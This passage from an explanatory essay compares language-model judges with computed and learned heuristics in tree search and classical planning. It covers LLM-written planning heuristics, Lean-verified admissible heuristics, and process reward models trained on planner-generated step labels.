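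Such tests can miss errors. Suppose the function only subtracts later numbers in the list from earlier ones. Every move still leaves one number fewer, so the code passes. But it produces 4 − 10 and not 10 − 4, so the search would wrongly treat 4, 4 and 10 as unsolvable. Cao and colleagues also test for missing moves, but only on examples for which someone has supplied the correct moves.

### Why is there so little direct comparison?

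Sharon sorts the evaluators used in tree search into three groups: prompted or trained models that judge a state, the probability that a language model assigns to its own text, and external functions, such as simulators and formal verifiers, that compute a value from the rules of the task.

Sharon tabulates twelve search set-ups from nine papers. None of the set-ups computes a heuristic from an explicit model of the task, but several have an exact check for finished solutions, such as evaluating the expression in the Game of 24 or running the finished program. Their developers had therefore already written down part of the task's rules and used them only at the end of the search.

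ToolChain\* and Q\* both run A\* search over a language model's reasoning. ToolChain\* estimates the remaining distance from stored plans and a language model's guess, while Q\* uses a trained model. Neither estimate is admissible, so neither system keeps A\*'s usual guarantee of finding an optimal path.

Sharon does not claim the table is complete, but the table suggests that very few experiments have used both a computed heuristic and a language-model evaluator in the same search. A fair test would change only the evaluator and keep the proposed steps and the search algorithm the same. The comparison by Katz and colleagues does not do this, because their program also generated the possible steps in place of the model, and it considered all of them.

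A search might be able to combine the two kinds of evaluator. Sharon suggests using an admissible heuristic as a floor under a language model's estimate of the remaining cost. This would correct estimates that are too low, but it would not by itself restore admissibility, which fails when an estimate is too high. A safer option is to order the states by the admissible heuristic and use the language model only to break ties, since A\* guarantees an optimal solution however it breaks them.

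### Heuristics that language models write

Experts used to write most heuristics for specific planning tasks by hand. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. It used eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. A domain is a family of tasks that share the same rules, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes through a maze.

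For each domain, a language model was given the same prompt 25 times, asking for a Python function that estimates the number of actions left. The function that did best on training tasks was then tested on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. The largest block-stacking task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

The search always extended the state with the lowest estimate and accepted any valid plan. The search program itself applied the rules, so a poor heuristic could slow the search but could not produce an invalid plan.

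The table compares the functions written by DeepSeek R1 with three alternatives. FF and the additive heuristic are established methods that work in any domain. The learned heuristic is trained statistically on tasks in each domain.

| Tasks solved, of 90 | FF, in Python | Written by R1, in Python | Additive, in C++ | Learned, in C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 44 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 29 | 31 |
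| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic (the lift) | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 51 | 28 |
| Total, of 720 | 243 | 373 | 324 | 371 |

R1's functions solved the most tasks overall, even though the Python planner runs much more slowly than the C++ one. They solved 130 more tasks than FF, and three domains account for 112 of that gain. They did worse than FF in Floortile.

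In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a corridor toward some loose nuts, collecting spanners that each tighten only one nut. The worker may leave a spanner behind, but the task becomes unsolvable if they needed it. R1's function adds a large penalty for every nut without an available spanner. None of the general heuristics in the comparison solved more than 30 of these tasks.

Producing the functions with R1 cost about 77 cents per domain. Only 8.5 percent of R1's functions crashed on every training task, compared with 64.5 percent of those from a much smaller model. The smaller model's best functions also solved fewer tasks than FF.

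R1's heuristics can overestimate, so they do not guarantee a shortest plan. The LeanPlan system, which Pereira and colleagues presented in October 2026, closes this gap. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol writes the heuristic together with a proof in Lean that it is admissible. The proof has to establish two facts:

- The heuristic is zero in every goal state.
- No action lowers the heuristic by more than the action costs.

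Over a whole plan, the heuristic then falls from its starting value to zero by no more than the plan's total cost, so the starting value can't be higher than that cost. In the lift example, boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, which lowers 2W + R by one, and a move removes at most one floor from F. The proof covers every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks far larger than the training tasks.

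Pereira and colleagues gave each planner five minutes per task in 13 domains, three of them new. LeanPlan found a shortest plan for 348 of the 1,170 tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner with general heuristics. One domain, Spanner, accounted for 42 of the 76 extra tasks. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still led by 276 to 242, but Scorpion solved more tasks in five of the other twelve domains.

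Before each search, LeanPlan checks that the task meets the proof's assumptions. It rejected three tasks in one of the new domains, including one that Scorpion solved. A similar check found an error in the competition's training data, which marked a tile as free although a robot was standing on it.

The Lean proofs don't fully certify dead ends. LeanPlan represents infinity by a very large number, so when it prunes a state, the proof shows only that any plan from there would cost at least that much. This makes no practical difference to the plans in the experiment, but it means LeanPlan can't certify that a task has no solution.

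Language models have also written heuristics for broader use. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had a model repeatedly modify heuristics that work in any domain. The best resulting heuristic solved more tasks in unseen domains than the strongest human-designed one. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers planning in which the task description includes ways to break large jobs into smaller ones. Searches with model-written heuristics examined fewer states than searches with one standard heuristic on 81 percent of the tasks they had in common, and fewer than searches with another on 98 percent.

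All these experiments compare computed or learned heuristics with one another. They show that a language model can write a good evaluator, but they don't measure how well the same model would judge each state itself.

### Legal steps that lead nowhere

Many tools can detect that a step is wrong, but not whether a correct step is useful. Sharon describes how the exact checks used on finished answers can extend to partial solutions. In the Game of 24, a program could reject a division by zero as soon as it appears. In planning, a simulator can reject an action whose conditions are not met. The simulator would still let the worker in Spanner walk past the last spanner, because that is a legal move.

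Lean has the same limitation. Suppose a solver has to prove that every whole number is even or odd. It can take an arbitrary number and choose to prove that the number is even. Lean accepts the choice, because proving either half would be enough. But an arbitrary number need not be even, so the proof can't be completed from there, even though Lean has reported no error.

Similarly, unit tests can show that one function sorts a list correctly, but not whether the rest of the program needs a sorted list.

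To turn such a check into a test for dead ends, a program must either apply it to every continuation, as in the Game of 24, or use a rule that covers them all. LeanPlan's heuristic for Spanner uses a rule. If three nuts are loose but the worker has one spanner and can reach only one more, the state is a dead end whatever the worker does next.

A planner can check both whether a move is legal and whether it makes progress, and Pisano and Navigli used one to label steps with five grades. Their planner runs A\* with an admissible heuristic, so it can identify moves on a shortest route. If it finds no plan after a move, the move counts as a dead end. The labelling runs on ordinary processors and needs no human raters or sampled completions.

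They trained PRMs on existing step labels, with and without the planning labels, and tested how well the PRMs found first errors. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench and on MR-Ben, a test that also covers biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

| PRM | ProcessBench, without | ProcessBench, with | Other subjects, without | Other subjects, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human labels (PRM800K) | 60.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
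| Llama, human labels (PRM800K) | 46.9 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, Monte Carlo labels (Math-Shepherd) | 30.4 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Existing Qwen PRM, trained further | 73.5 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4 percent on ProcessBench, but most of it comes from one weak process reward model, which improved by 45 percent. The other three improved by 0.1 to 5 percent. The gains in other subjects were more consistent, although the scores stayed low. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data.

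The labels helped far more with planning itself. The existing Qwen PRM's F1 rose from 17 to 90 on a kind of planning problem that the researchers had left out of training. Before that, it accepted every flawless solution but located only a tenth of the errors.

The planning labels include few dead ends because most of the chosen puzzles remain solvable from almost any position. PRMs trained on these labels therefore learn from many more examples of illegal moves and detours than of legal moves that make a puzzle unsolvable.

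### Where hand-written rules lose

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an evaluation written largely by hand, although the history of board games is the best-known argument against hand-written evaluation. In chess, you can tell a good deal about who is ahead by counting the pieces. Yao and colleagues mention Deep Blue as an example of a programmed heuristic and AlphaGo as a learned one.

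Nobody found an equally good formula for Go, where all stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern around them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top player Lee Sedol in 2016, relied partly on a neural network trained to predict the winner from a position. Chess programs later adopted neural networks too. Stockfish, one of the strongest, added one in 2020 and has since dropped its hand-written evaluation.

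AlphaGo's success supports training an evaluator on known outcomes more than it supports asking a general language model to judge unfinished work. Go has exact rules, and a program can score every finished game, so developers could generate millions of positions with known results. Half-finished research plans have no comparable supply of known results. AlphaGo also combined its learned evaluation with a search that applied Go's rules.

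Hand-written heuristics can fail even when a task has exact rules. In the puzzle games of *PuzzleJAX* (2025), the built-in heuristics often gave little or misleading guidance. But *PuzzleJAX* could not show that a learned heuristic substantially improved on ordinary A\*, and the language-model agents it tested did poorly on most games.

A heuristic can also fail on the real task even when it is accurate for the formal one. In the lift example, a move counts as one action whether the lift travels one floor or twenty, so the plan with the fewest actions may keep passengers waiting longer than another plan would. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate description can lead to unsafe plans as well as inefficient ones.

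A program first has to extract the state from reasoning written as text. This is easy when each thought ends with a list of the remaining numbers and hard when the solver writes freely. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) describe a trade-off in checking whether a state meets the goal. A programmed check requires the model to write in a fixed format and works for only one domain, while a prompted model is more general but less reliable.

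Open-ended work may have no suitable heuristic. In the creative-writing task that Yao and colleagues used, a program could check that each paragraph ends with the required sentence, but not whether the passage is coherent, which was the point of the task. A program could score something related, such as how many words neighboring paragraphs share, but a search using that score would favor repetition.

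### Which conditions favor each side?

Whether a task-specific heuristic is the better choice depends heavily on how often the same rules come up. LeanPlan's agent took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain. Spread over the 90 test tasks in each domain, that is 19 cents per task, and further tasks need no model calls. A language-model judge costs something for every state it scores but needs little preparation, so it may be cheaper for a problem that comes up only once.

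Computed heuristics can also keep working on tasks much larger than the ones used to develop them. In the competition domains, 595 test tasks had more objects than any training task. LeanPlan solved 53 of them and Scorpion 13. No equivalent result exists for language-model judges, but in step-labeling tests, they found the first error less accurately as solutions got longer.

To beat a general evaluator, a task-specific heuristic has to be able to compute the danger quickly from the task's rules. In Spanner, counting spanners is enough, and heuristics that did this more than doubled the number of tasks solved. In Sokoban, boxes can block one another, but LeanPlan's heuristic considers each box as if the others weren't there. Scorpion solved one more task than LeanPlan and usually examined fewer states.

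A trained evaluator is a strong alternative when a program can generate many tasks and check the outcomes. In experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, the learned heuristic solved almost exactly as many tasks overall as R1's code. It solved more in five of the eight domains, but in Transport it solved 28 tasks while R1's code solved 59. A developer with training tasks can try both and keep the better one for each domain.

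A language model's judgment is most valuable when each step takes a lot of time or money. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) used a language model to guide its search through 100 hard Games of 24. It solved all of them within 150 operations and was on average 70.8 percent faster than unguided depth-first search, measured in operations. Using fewer operations saves almost no time in arithmetic, because a computer can do thousands of them during one model call. If each operation were a laboratory test, the savings could easily outweigh the time and cost of the calls.

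When no program can check even the finished work, a general evaluator has to make the main judgment. Exact checks can still help with the parts that have rules, such as whether the figures in a memo match those in its source. Similarly, FaithSieve's Lean checks helped GPT-5.4 find errors in proofs written in ordinary language.
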